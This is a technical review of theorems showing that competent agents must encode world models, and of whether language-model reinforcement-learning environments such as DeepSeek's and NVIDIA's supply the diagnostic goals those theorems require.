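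Nayebi turns this into a theorem. If a policy treats two histories alike when they require opposite and confident bets, its average failure rate must be at least c/2 times the share of the evaluation in which such conflicts arise. A low enough failure rate therefore rules out policies that ignore the difference. For a language model with its whole transcript in context, the theorem requires the model's choices to depend on the old edit, but it doesn't require a separate memory store. It applies only if the evaluation includes bets for which the edit matters.

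### Fewer and simpler goals

The results so far use the same diagnostic goals as the 2025 proof. Cifuentes also gives a proof in which the agent chooses between just two sequences at a time. If it takes one opening action, the next r runs must all fail, and if it takes the other, the next N runs must all pass. A perfect agent chooses the action whose sequence is more likely.

For the flaky test with N = 10, ten passes in a row have a probability of 0.028. The agent prefers two failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.09, but it prefers the ten passes to three failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.027. From these two choices, an observer can place the pass rate between about 0.70 and 0.755. As N grows, the error shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, which is faster than in the 2025 theorem, and the number of goals the proof needs grows only in proportion to N. The result also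 holds for imperfect agents with δ below one half, but needs about three times the depth. It assumes a deterministic policy, so it can't be combined with the result for randomized policies.

These goals are simple to write down but would be hard to train on. The better side of an "at most k or more than k" bet always has at least a one-half chance of success, but with long unbroken runs, both sides have almost none. Thirteen passes in a row already happen less than once in a hundred tries, the point at which DeepSeek discarded tasks as too hard, and the chance of a hundred in a row is about 3 in 10 quadrillion. The theorem still applies to such goals because its failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy, but a trainer who sees only successes and failures could not tell a perfect agent from a hopeless one.

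### Models of some actions but not others

An agent that is competent at only some of the things it could do may need only a partial world model. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues study this case in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), using robots that move blocks on a table. An *affordance* is a state paired with an action that reliably does what the agent intends in that state. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block, but not when the gripper is across the room.

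Their competence condition has three parameters. An agent is (n, ζ, δ)-optimal if, for a task drawn at random from those of depth up to n, the probability that its regret exceeds ζ is less than δ. Regret here is the plain difference between the best achievable chance of success and the agent's own, and δ is a share of tasks and no longer a failure rate. The agent may fail badly at some tasks, as long as they are rare. For a deterministic agent of this kind, the policy yields an estimate for every affordance such that

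Pr(|P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ),

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))), ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)) and ε is any positive number.

φ is a typical error, which shrinks with the square root of depth. The inequality limits the chance of an error more than ε above φ. With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, φ is about 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.105 is at most 0.0004. With δ = 0.1 that chance may be as high as 0.19, and with δ = 0.4 the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit.

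These strong guarantees assume that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. Independent errors largely cancel out when an observer combines many bets. The assumption excludes the errors that most need detecting, those caused by a false belief, because they cluster and so don't cancel. The agent that mistakes a pass rate of 0.7 for 0.75, for example, goes wrong only on one unbroken block of values of k.

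Khetarpal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they prompted a language model to list the useful actions in a state and then predict their effects. With three blocks, a search over these actions found a rewarding arrangement after 2.75 simulations on average, while a search over all actions found none within its budget of four. The averages cover only four runs. The experiment supports the claim that partial models reduce the computation needed for planning, but it does not test the theorem, because the researchers asked the language model for predictions directly instead of recovering them from its choices.

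The minimum size of a partial model depends on the agent's habits as well as its abilities. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, describe an environment with one hidden bit. One action redraws the bit at random, another leaves it unchanged, and the agent gets a noisy reading after each. A model that predicts the readings for every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many internal states, because longer runs of readings of the same bit can always lead to new degrees of belief about it. But if a controller never leaves the bit unchanged more than twice in a row, it can reach only a few of those beliefs, and a small finite model can predict its readings. An agent whose success depends only on its usual routine may therefore need to model only that routine.

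Nayebi points out that a complete set of transition probabilities predicts what will happen if the agent takes an action, but not what would have happened on a past occasion if the agent had acted differently. An observer might learn that a test passes 70% of the time alone and 60% of the time in the full suite, and still not know whether the run that just failed in the suite would have passed alone.

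### Agents with a single reward

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes a reward, while the theorems so far concern agents that accept many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an observer learns about an environment from a policy that is optimal for one reward. They assume the observer initially considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. If the environment has S states and A actions, the policy then conveys exactly S × log₂ A bits about it, as long as the reward is a non-constant function of the state.

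The proof works by counting deterministic policies without memory. Each one assigns one of A actions to each of S states, so there are A^S of them. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Environments with more than one optimal policy are rare enough to ignore. Knowing which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/A^S of them.

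For 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to about 46 bits, enough to rule out all but one in every 95 trillion possible environments. But an environment of that size has 1,900 independent probabilities, and narrowing the range of each by less than 2% would rule out as many. Harwood and colleagues therefore prove that a policy for a single reward must carry some information about the world, but far too little for an accurate world model. Their result also covers only optimal, deterministic, memoryless agents that see the whole state, and they leave suboptimal agents to future work.

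### Necessity depends on what the goals test

An agent's choices may reveal how its environment works even if the agent randomizes, fails at some goals and sees only part of the state. But necessity is "task-relative," as Nayebi writes, so no theorem can guarantee that the agent encodes a probability that none of its goals depend on.

For a language model, the relevant average is the success rate that training raises, measured over tasks that developers choose. A 95% success rate on those tasks limits the model's errors about an outcome's probability only to the extent that the tasks require choices that depend on that probability. If a model can score 95% while treating a flaky test as perfectly reliable, its score is no evidence that it knows how often the test passes. Whether the theorems apply to trained models therefore depends on which outcomes' probabilities affect the choices they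 must make in training, and in which environments.

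## Many environments are not many goals in one environment

The theorems assume an environment with given states and actions, but a language model's training does not come divided into them. Anyone applying the theorems has to decide what counts as an action, and that decision determines what the guaranteed world model describes.

### Three descriptions of the same episode

The simplest description of one-answer training treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. Because the episode ends after one step, *CPGD* (2025), a paper on making such training more stable, leaves transition probabilities out of this description. Applying the theorems requires adding an outcome, such as "the checker accepts the answer". The goal of seeing that outcome in the next step has depth one, so the result about myopic agents applies. An optimal model's answer shows that no other answer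 was more likely to pass, but it doesn't show how likely any answer was to pass.

Researchers also describe the same episode token by token. In *From r to Q* (2024), the state is all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) adds that the answer's last token leads to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves, and that any reward comes with that token.

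On this description, if the model writes "therefore", the next state is the old text followed by "therefore", with probability 1. A complete world model of this environment fits in a line of code, and an agent can have it without knowing any mathematics. This holds even for a proof of 2,000 tokens, which takes 2,000 steps and so looks like the long task that the theorems require. The hard part is finding a text that the checker accepts, but that difficulty lies in the goal, and the theorems are about transitions. Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply here anyway, because the text only grows and the agent can never return to an earlier state.

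Agentic training allows a third description, in which each complete tool call is an action. The state is then the condition of a file system, a website or a simulator, and the tokens the model writes between calls are part of how it chooses an action. The transition probabilities now describe uncertain outcomes, such as whether a test passes after an edit. The state has to exclude the transcript, because the transcript grows with every call and including it would mean that no state ever recurs. The 2025 theorem permits leaving it out because the theorem's agent can use the whole history, which the transcript can provide.

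How much there is to model still depends on the tools. DeepSeek's trip-planning tools only read a database, so the transitions are trivial until the model submits its plan. The model doesn't initially know the database's contents, which are a hidden part of the state, and only the theorems about predicting observations are relevant to that hidden part. In code repair, edits and commands change the files, so the transitions that the 2025 theorem concerns are nontrivial.

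All three descriptions are correct, and a single trained model can fit all of them. The theorems guarantee nothing of interest under the answer-level and token-level descriptions, but this isn't evidence against a world model of the sandbox. For training on mathematics problems without tools, however, the theorems give no reason to expect a world model, no matter how well the model performs.

### Training environments joined into one

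In their 2025 theorem, Richens and colleagues assume many goals in a single environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other. DeepSeek's environments, of which there are about 1,800, are separate. One could define a large environment that contains all their states, but it would not meet this assumption because the agent could not move between its parts.

This gap makes the competence condition trivial for goals in a different environment. Suppose an episode begins in the travel database and the goal is for a test to pass in a code sandbox. No sequence of actions leads there, so the best achievable chance is zero. The condition requires a chance of at least (1 − δ) × 0, which any behaviour satisfies. An agent that starts in the travel database could therefore meet the condition on every sandbox goal while knowing nothing about the sandbox. Nayebi makes the same assumption about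 reachability in *What Capable Agents Must Know* to exclude "permanently isolated regions".

Each training episode begins with a new goal and an empty transcript, so the model is never trained on a goal that spans two episodes, and there is no competence at such goals for the theorem to use. This holds even if the random draw of an environment for each episode counts as a transition, which would connect the environments by letting the agent eventually get from any starting state to any other.

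A more natural fix is to apply the theorem to each environment separately. If the model has a low failure rate on the diagnostic goals of one sandbox, its choices there determine a model of that sandbox. This is sound, but each environment then needs its own diagnostic goals.

The information bound that Harwood and colleagues proved implies that an optimal policy for one reward conveys about 46 bits in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A thousand such environments with one reward each would yield about 46,000 bits, spread over 1.9 million independent probabilities. A thousand rewards in a single environment could yield up to the same 46,000 bits about only 1,900 probabilities, or about 24 bits for each. The real figure would be lower, because policies for related rewards convey some of the same information. Training that adds environments, rather than goals within them, increases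 the number of probabilities to be modelled as fast as it increases the evidence about them.

The boundary between environments is partly a choice. A thousand software projects in the same kind of Linux container could count as one environment with a thousand starting states, because an agent with a shell could in principle delete one project and type in another. This restores reachability, but evidence from one project still doesn't count towards another, because the theorem bounds the error for each transition separately and doesn't take similarity between states into account. A person who knows what the delete command does in one folder can guess what it does in the next, but the theorem doesn't require an agent to make that inference.

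### The environment as hidden information

Another repair treats all the sandboxes as one environment whose hidden state includes which sandbox the agent is in. The proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* doesn't cover this case, because it requires that the agent can eventually reach every state, and no action can move the agent from one sandbox to another.

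*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) shows how an agent could plan in such a setting. The example is a delivery rover that moves to a place where friction or visibility differs, without knowing which has changed. Each observation depends on both the rover's state and the change, so the rover can't estimate them separately. It has to keep a joint probability for every combination of state and change, and update it after each observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that standard planning methods still work with these joint probabilities. Their result describes what an agent can do with a model of each possible environment, but does not show that a successful agent must have such models.

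Nayebi's theorem about memory does prove necessity, and it does not assume reachability. Here the agent has to remember which of two similar-looking sandboxes it is in. If a test has at least a 75% chance of passing in one sandbox and at least a 75% chance of failing in the other, an agent with an average failure rate of 5% over such pairs can confuse the sandboxes in at most 15% of the cases where the difference matters.

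The necessity result requires the agent to keep track of which environment it is in, but only where the difference reverses a confident bet. The prompt often identifies the environment, since it lists the available tools and a travel agent's tools are unlike a programmer's, so a model can meet this requirement by reading its instructions. Showing that the model also knows how each environment works requires bets about what happens inside that environment.

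### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

An earlier theorem does concern changing environments. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the reward fixed and changes how the environment works, which is called a *domain shift*. It describes the environment with a causal model, which consists of a graph showing which variables directly influence which, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes.

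The shifts in their theorem are *local interventions*, which force a variable to a fixed value or remap its values by a fixed rule, regardless of the other variables. For example, an intervention could force a test to fail or swap pass and fail. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities.

Suppose an agent is rewarded for correctly predicting whether a test will pass. The test passes 70% of the time when the network is up and 10% of the time when it is down. An observer who doesn't know these figures tells the agent that the network will be kept up with probability q and that otherwise the test will be forced to fail. The chance of a pass is then 0.7q, so an optimal agent stops predicting a pass when q drops below 5/7, where that chance is one half. The observer sees where the agent switches and divides one half by 5/7 to get 0.7. Keeping the network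 down and sometimes forcing the test to pass gives 0.1 in the same way. Since the two figures differ, the network must influence the test. Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* works through an abstract example with these numbers.

The 2025 proof also infers probabilities from a switching point, but the observer varies the goal and keeps the environment fixed. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains why the method of varying the environment extends to larger graphs. To secure the reward despite disturbances, the agent must know how the reward's immediate causes behave, then what influences those causes, and so on back through the graph.

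Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks that meet their assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the exact graph and probabilities for every variable that influences the reward. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the reward but never its average. If the agent's expected reward falls short of the best by up to δ (a difference in reward, not a failure rate) in each changed environment, the recovered model is approximate. For small δ, its error grows in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies whose shortfall is proportional to the model's error.

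Their result has two main assumptions. The first, *domain dependence*, is that no single policy is best under every distribution of the environment's variables. Without it, an agent could use the same policy everywhere and ignore every change. The second is that the agent's decision does not influence any variable that affects the reward. Predicting whether a test will pass satisfies this assumption, because predicting a pass doesn't make the test pass. The assumption fails when an agent edits a file and is rewarded for the state of that file. Richens and Everitt list Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, among the tasks their theorems don't cover.

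The agent in their theorem also knows what has changed. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment and must make good decisions without first experimenting on them. This assumption does not make the theorem less general, because an agent that does well without being told about the change could do equally well when told, by ignoring the information.

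*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the restriction to decisions without side effects is unnecessary. In the workshop version, the observer needs the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions, a complete list of the variables, and advance knowledge of what the action affects immediately and how. For sequential tasks, this advance knowledge covers only effects within the same time step, and the procedure recovers the effects on the next one. The theorem therefore applies to sequential tasks, but it assumes an optimal agent, and no trained language model is optimal under every change to its sandbox.

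### Why a changed environment demands more than a new goal

Suppose a build command leaves behind both a lock file and a failing test 30% of the time, and neither otherwise. An agent that knows these odds can plan for any goal in the sandbox as it stands. Then an administrator blocks the creation of lock files. The test will now always pass if the lock file was causing the failure, but it will still fail 30% of the time if the failure was causing the lock file. The agent needs to know which causes which, and it can't learn this from the original odds because they are the same in both cases.

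Richens and colleagues use this structure, in which two variables change in the same step, to argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The transition probabilities alone are enough to compute an optimal policy for every goal. They contain some causal information, because they cover the effects of the agent's own actions. If the agent could delete the lock file and rerun the test, it could find out what deleting the file does. But almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either direction of causation between two variables that change in the same step.

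However, Richens and Everitt show that optimal policies for one reward under all domain shifts determine the optimal policies for other rewards in the same environment. Training across many environments could therefore support a stronger conclusion than training on many goals, but only if the environments vary in the way their theorem requires.

### Do randomized training environments count as interventions?

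Richens and Everitt take their result to mean that agents trained for reward across many environments have an incentive to learn a causal world model, since they can't generalize without one. They add that this incentive doesn't guarantee they will learn one, because no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined.

Some randomization fits Richens and Everitt's definition. A program that generates travel databases with higher or lower hotel prices performs local interventions on the prices. One that makes a test flaky in some copies of a sandbox and reliable in others does much the same to the test. But replacing the travel database with a software project changes which variables exist, and Richens and Everitt list this among the changes that are not naturally interventions. The theorem therefore mostly doesn't cover variety across task families, which is what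 developers mean when they count environments. It is more likely to apply to variety within a single generator.

Even there, the randomization has to change which policy is best. If the agent can look up all the prices before it chooses a hotel, the best policy is to look them up and choose accordingly, whatever they are. Domain dependence fails in that case, and success across a million databases doesn't show that the agent knows what determines prices. Randomization can test causal knowledge only if it alters something the agent can't look up before it matters, such as how reliable a test is.

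The full set of interventions is also very large. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leaving it alone, forcing it to yes, forcing it to no, and swapping its values. Ten such variables allow more than a million combinations, before counting mixtures of them. The proof doesn't use them all, and Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set would still reveal some causal knowledge, though they don't work out how much. If a generator varies only prices and ratings, it is hard to see how good results across its databases could reveal the causal relations among other variables.

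### Actions that cannot be undone

Reachability can also fail within a single training environment. A command may permanently destroy a project, and submitting an answer usually ends the episode. Either one prevents the repeated attempts that the 2025 proof relies on.

Suppose the command that corrupts a project once in a hundred uses does so irreversibly. The proof's diagnostic goals require the agent to complete all N uses whichever way it bets, but it can't continue after a corruption. It can therefore win a bet on "more than zero" corruptions only if the corruption happens on the last use. Which bet is better depends on whether corruption on that use is more likely than not. A perfect agent bets on "at most zero" at any depth, so an observer learns only that the risk per use is below one half.

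A different goal avoids this problem. The agent bets either that the project survives r uses or that the corruption happens during them, and it does not have to continue after the corruption. A perfect agent stops betting on survival at r = 69, the same point as for reversible damage, which implies a risk of about 1% per use. The goal is still an either-or choice between sequences, so it belongs to the class that Richens and colleagues define, though their proof does not use it. This kind of argument can therefore cover some irreversible risks, provided that the agent is competent at the modified goals.

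Submission is harder to handle because it ends the episode whether the answer passes or fails. The agent gets one attempt, and its bet on the result shows only whether it treats success as more likely than failure. A finer estimate would need something like the lotteries in Nayebi's theorem.

### Websites that change

Stationarity, the assumption that transition probabilities stay fixed, is plausible for a sandbox that starts from the same files every time, but much less plausible for a live website, where stock runs out, prices change and designers rearrange the pages. If a click on a booking site had a 0.7 chance of leading to an available room in March and has a 0.2 chance in June, the recovered model has no single probability to approximate.

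Ceriscioli and Mohan give a farming example. During the rainy season the soil is already saturated, so irrigation makes no difference, and an observer would conclude from two rainy days that irrigation and soil moisture are unrelated. The same procedure in the dry season would show a strong effect. They suggest either adding the time to the state or repeating the procedure for each period, and both require an agent that is optimal in every period.

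Adding the time to the state satisfies the assumption that transition probabilities are fixed, but may break the assumption that the agent can return to earlier states. If a booking site is busy every Friday, adding the day of the week makes the probabilities fixed, and the agent can still return to earlier states because Fridays recur. Adding the calendar date also makes the probabilities fixed, but no date recurs, so the agent can never return to an earlier state. Similarly, after a one-off redesign of the site, the agent cannot return to any state from before the redesign.

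Nayebi's lottery method avoids this problem by estimating only the agent's implied probability for some event at a given point in a history. An observer can apply it at any point without assumptions about how the environment will change. To recover compact rules for how the agent's predictions should change with each new observation, Nayebi needs further assumptions, which he thinks may hold in "restricted, resettable, finite-workflow deployments".

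Many training environments are restricted and resettable in this way. The contents of DeepSeek's travel database, for example, stay the same from one attempt to the next. This makes the theorems easier to apply, but any model they guarantee is a model of the database. Whether it also describes the real hotels in Hangzhou depends on how accurate the database is.

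## Whether the training tasks cover the goals that the theorems need

The theorems require separate diagnostic goals for each training environment, so how far they apply depends on which goals developers set in each one. Several developers have described their training tasks in enough detail to compare them with the goals in the proofs.

### What the collections contain

DeepSeek trained on 85,267 agent tasks, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* divides into four types.

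| Task type | Tasks | Share | Where the model acts | Where the tasks come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | Live web search | Agents wrote questions about obscure entities |
| Code repair | 24,667 | 29% | Copies of real software projects | DeepSeek mined bug reports and their fixes |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | A notebook that runs Python | DeepSeek collected problems in mathematics, logic and data science |
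| General | 4,417 | 5% | Synthesized databases and tools | An automated agent wrote them |

For search tasks, one agent explored an entity with search tools and wrote a question and an answer. Several other agents then tried to answer the question. DeepSeek kept the question only if a verifying agent confirmed the original answer and found all the other agents' answers wrong. For code repair, DeepSeek started from millions of reported issues in software projects on GitHub and the changes that resolved them. An agent installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept the project if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing test.

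The general tasks come from *environment synthesis*, in which a language model builds both the environment and the task. As in the trip-planning example, DeepSeek's agent first filled a database and wrote tools for querying it. It then proposed a simple task with two Python functions, one to solve it and one to check the solution. The solving function could access the data only through the tools. The agent then made the task harder in rounds, rewriting both functions and adding tools as needed.

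DeepSeek's 1,827 synthesized environments hold only the 4,417 general tasks out of 85,267 tasks in total, or about 2.4 each. The code-repair tasks have tens of thousands of separate environments, roughly one per task. Many goals share an environment only in the search and notebook tasks. A search mostly reads the web, so a model of its transitions would have little to describe. The notebook gives such a model more to describe, because each piece of code changes what the next piece will do.

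Developers count environments differently. DeepSeek counts each synthesized database as an environment, while NVIDIA counts whole task packages. The 21 environments in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* drew on 37 datasets, covering subjects from mathematics and safety to puzzles and terminal use. For much of its agent training, NVIDIA did not run full episodes. It took recorded episodes from an expert model, picked turns where the model in training was unsure what to do, and rewarded actions similar to the expert's. The goal at each of these turns is to match the expert, which a model can do without knowing what its action will cause. NVIDIA's separate software-repair stage did run whole episodes and rewarded the model when the tests passed.

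Most tasks in the collection for a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, require only one answer. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 93,244 tasks in seven subsets. Six subsets require a single response to a science question, a mathematics problem, a programming problem or a formatting instruction, and only the workplace-assistant subset takes several turns. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing of interest for at least 87% of the tasks.

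Other developers have focused on software. For *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu built more than 10,000 checkable scenarios from real software issues and terminal tasks. It also added search tasks and an environment for making slides, where a program renders each slide and checks its layout. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a method meant to produce millions of environments from software repositories, which its developers applied to the model Qwen3-Max-Thinking. For *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the company Prime Intellect installed environments from a public hub and combined their task lists into one, with a column recording which environment each task belongs to. The model therefore trains on all the tasks in one run, but it still can't get from one environment to another through its own actions.

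Most of these figures describe open models. NVIDIA also publishes training data, including the post-training collection that *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists, so outsiders can inspect the tasks. Making the same comparison for a closed model would require its task list, or at least a breakdown like DeepSeek's. Closed collections could be broader. DeepSeek tested several models on 50 of its general tasks, and GPT-5 solved 62% on the first attempt while DeepSeek's own previous model solved 12%. But these scores don't show which training goals produced them.

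### How many goals the proof uses

The 2025 proof uses about one diagnostic goal per attempt for each transition, so an environment with S states and A actions requires about N × A × S² goals for N attempts. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts, that is 100,000 goals of depth 101. If the depth is limited to 50, each goal can include only 24 attempts, and the total falls to 48,000 goals.

DeepSeek's synthesized environments are far larger than this toy environment, but they have an average of only 2.4 goals each. An environment with just ten files, each in one of two versions, has 1,024 states. With five actions and 50 attempts, the proof would use about 262 million goals for that environment.

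These numbers overstate the gap, because the proof's goals are sufficient but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Richens and colleagues expect that tasks outside their formal class of goals could also work. With the halving method, an observer needs only about six queries per transition, or 12,000 in the toy environment. Most of those queries are about transitions that can't happen, since each action has at most five possible results in any state.

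An agent also doesn't have to train on the diagnostic goals to be competent at them. The agents in the 20-state experiment trained on no goals. Each estimated the transition probabilities from a record of 500 to 10,000 random steps, then used those estimates to plan for whatever goal it received. At a maximum depth of 50, the average error of the recovered model fell from 0.157 for the shortest record to 0.034 for the longest. All the diagnostic goals depend on the same 2,000 probabilities, so an agent with good estimates of them can handle goals it has never seen.

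However, Richens and colleagues gave these agents an explicit world model from the start, so the experiment shows that the recovery procedure works but isn't evidence that training on tasks creates a world model. A language model's competence at untrained goals has to be measured, and it can be uneven. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on tool use raised the pass rate on one benchmark by 23 points for human-resources tasks and by 5 points for customer support tasks, the latter within the margin of error.

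The kind of goal matters more than the number of goals, because a few well-chosen goals that make the agent bet on an outcome can be enough to determine that outcome's probability when a million unrelated tasks are not.

### Tasks that are cheap to run and check

Critics usually complain that training collections cover too narrow a range of subjects. Sherry Yang's position paper, *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026), attributes this to cost. Reinforcement learning needs many trials, which are cheap in games, mathematics and coding but expensive when each one occupies a robot, a laboratory or a long machine-learning run. Yang argues that this cost has kept successes in the cheap domains from carrying over to the expensive ones. Agents may since have improved in some expensive domains, particularly machine-learning engineering, but cost still explains why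 collections contain so much code and mathematics.

The supply of ready-made answers has a similar effect. *SETA* (2026), which builds training environments for terminal work, notes that earlier large collections came from software repositories, where developers' changes provide the supervision. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that SWE-Gym, one of the first open training environments for software agents, had only 2,438 tasks, while its successor R2E-Gym had more than 8,000. Benchmarks also influence the choice of subjects. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA built a finance environment around the abilities that a specific finance benchmark measures.

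Lyu, Wang and colleagues (*Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, 2026) argue that open datasets for training agents consist mostly of web search and mathematics tasks. A search tool or a code interpreter is usually enough to solve these tasks, so a model gets little practice with unfamiliar tools.

The theorems can apply to a single code sandbox even if the model has never seen a robot, so a narrow range of subjects doesn't rule them out by itself. The objection is stronger when applied to the kinds of goals that developers set within those subjects.

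In a typical code-repair task, each copy of a project comes with one issue and one set of tests. Because each starting state has only one goal, the model could ignore the stated goal and still succeed by doing whatever the project seems to need. With the diagnostic goals, the starting state stays fixed while the goal changes slightly, to find the point at which the agent's choice changes.

The tasks also tend to have a solution that is certain to work. DeepSeek's agent had to write a function that solved each general task, and each code-repair task came with a known fix. A model that finds such a solution does not need to weigh risks. By contrast, even a perfect agent often fails a diagnostic goal near the switching point, and such a goal tests whether the agent chooses the option more likely to succeed.

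Some developers deliberately remove uncertainty. Lyu and colleagues use a language model to simulate the tools, and they store earlier calls and replies so that the same call gets the same answer in every attempt at a task. Otherwise, the same action could lead to success in one attempt and failure in another, which would make the training signal for that action inconsistent. Zhipu discards attempts that fail because the sandbox crashed. Both choices make training more stable, but neither rewards the model for learning how often a tool answers the same call differently or a sandbox crashes.

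DeepSeek's filter for code projects may do something similar. Suppose a project has ten flaky tests, each passing 70% of the time regardless of the code, and DeepSeek runs the tests once before the fix and once after. Each test has a 21% chance of passing before and failing after, which would look as if the fix had broken it. The project has only about a 9% chance of getting through the filter.

Predictable tools wouldn't be a problem if the tasks required the model to predict their output. A bet on a single test run, placed before the model sees the result, would show whether it expects a pass. But in code repair, the model can usually edit a file, run the tests, read the output and edit again. It needs some idea of which edits are worth trying, but it doesn't have to commit to a prediction of the test results.

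### Synthesis, simulated users and relabelled goals

Environment synthesis is a good way to widen the range of subjects that training tasks cover. Lyu and colleagues generated 15,096 tasks from descriptions of imaginary people, such as an engineer debugging a database. Each task has its own tools, about four on average, and took about 25,000 tokens to produce. *SETA* converts material from many sources into terminal environments with automatic checks. Neither method depends on a supply of repaired software.

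So far, however, synthesis has mostly added environments rather than goals within each environment. Lyu and colleagues create a new set of tools for every task, so they have only one goal per environment, compared with DeepSeek's 2.4. A program that can write a database, its tools and a checker could write fifty checkers for the same database, but developers choose not to, presumably because they want models that can handle unfamiliar tools.

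Simulated users add some uncertainty. Lyu and colleagues rewrite each task so that the instructions leave out important details, which a language model playing the user reveals only if asked. The user might know that a new version of the software went live just before the errors began. NVIDIA used simulated customers on a larger scale for *Nemotron 3 Super*, with 279,116 conversations in 838 domains, though for imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Such tasks train a model to notice what it doesn't know. But Lyu and colleagues base the reward on the share of required questions the model asks and the share of sub-goals it completes, and give no reward if it does anything forbidden. This favours removing uncertainty by asking, which a model can do well without judging which answer is more likely.

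A simulator can also leave more to chance. In *Memphis* (2026), a language model uses a file of facts and a list of possible setbacks to simulate the workers, shops, client and traffic around an agent that is organizing a job. The agent has to plan around people who might let it down, so its success depends partly on its estimate of that risk. Training on tasks like this would come closer to the theorems' goals than training on databases that always give the same reply.

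Yang's paper and *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) both propose putting a world model between the agent and the real environment to reduce the resources needed for feedback. If that world model is a learned simulator, developers could reset it to the same state and set many goals there, even in robotics. The simulator would be separate from any world model inside the agent. The theorems could then guarantee that a competent agent encoded the simulator's probabilities, including any that differed from the real environment's.

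Another reply is to relabel episodes, scoring them for goals that nobody set at the time. Suppose a model bets that the flaky test will pass more than six times in ten runs, and it passes four times. The bet did not affect the test, so the same ten runs also determine which side would have won for every other value of k. A program can score all of those goals without running anything again.

Relabelling lets the trainer cover the proof's large number of goals with far fewer attempts. The 20-state environment has only 100 combinations of state and action. Trying each one 50 times takes 5,000 attempts, plus the steps needed to return to each state, and every result counts towards all 20 possible next states. Those attempts therefore provide one scored example of each of the 100,000 diagnostic goals. The trainer also has to score the losing bets. A common form of relabelling keeps only the goals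 that an episode achieved, which would make every bet appear to win.

The theorem about partial models also lowers the requirement, since it assumes competence only at tasks built from actions that reliably do what the agent intends. The agent wouldn't need to predict what happens when it uses tools in pointless ways, but training would still need to include goals that depend on the remaining probabilities.

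Ordinary tasks contain some bets that nobody designed. Suppose a model is close to its turn limit (200 in *SWE-Universe*). It can try either a quick patch that works half the time or a repair with three steps that each work 90% of the time. The repair succeeds about 73% of the time, so a competent model chooses it. An observer who knows the model is competent can infer from this choice that the repair is at least about as likely to work as the patch. Training on thousands of projects rewards thousands of such choices, but each gives only a loose comparison, and they concern different probabilities. To estimate any one probability closely, the observer needs several bets on it with different odds.

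### Goals that would close the gap

Developers would need to add goals that share a starting state, require the agent to commit before it sees the result, and have a best choice that changes with the probability of an outcome. These goals don't have to look like the artificial bets in the proofs.

For example, a model could be given a deployment script that sometimes fails at random and have to configure the smallest number of attempts that gives at least a 95% chance of success. If the script works 70% of the time, the right number is three. But three is right for any success rate between about 0.63 and 0.78, so one correct answer reveals the rate only roughly. For targets of 99% and 99.9%, the right numbers are four and six. Together, the three correct answers narrow the rate to between about 0.68 and 0.75. The task is ordinary engineering, and a program can check the answers exactly because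 whoever built the environment set the success rate.

The model must not be able to look up the rate. If the rate is the same in every episode and the model has to answer before running the script, it can answer correctly only by using what it has already learned about that script. If the rate instead varies between copies of the environment and the model can run the script first, a correct answer shows that it can estimate a rate from a few observations. The model's choices then encode a prediction for that copy at that moment, but the finished policy need not contain a fixed rate for the script.

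Noise is another difficulty, and one reason developers avoid such goals. At k = 7 in the flaky-test goal, a model that always makes the better bet still loses 38% of the time. A filter that removes tasks that are too easy or too hard would classify this one as moderately difficult, even when the model has nothing left to learn from it. In a synthesized environment, the trainer can avoid the noise by rewarding each bet with its true chance of winning (0.62 for the better side and 0.38 for the other) instead of the result of a particular series of runs.

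The number of extra goals would be manageable. Suppose each of DeepSeek's 1,827 synthesized environments had 20 commands that could work or fail, and a trainer set 50 diagnostic goals for each command. *Nemotron 3 Super* processed 256 prompts per training step, and at that rate one pass through the resulting 1.8 million or so goals would take about 7,100 steps. This is a lot for goals that serve no customer directly, but DeepSeek's reinforcement learning already ran for thousands of steps. The environments would need the bigger change, because DeepSeek's example tools only read a database and would have to be modified so that they could fail.

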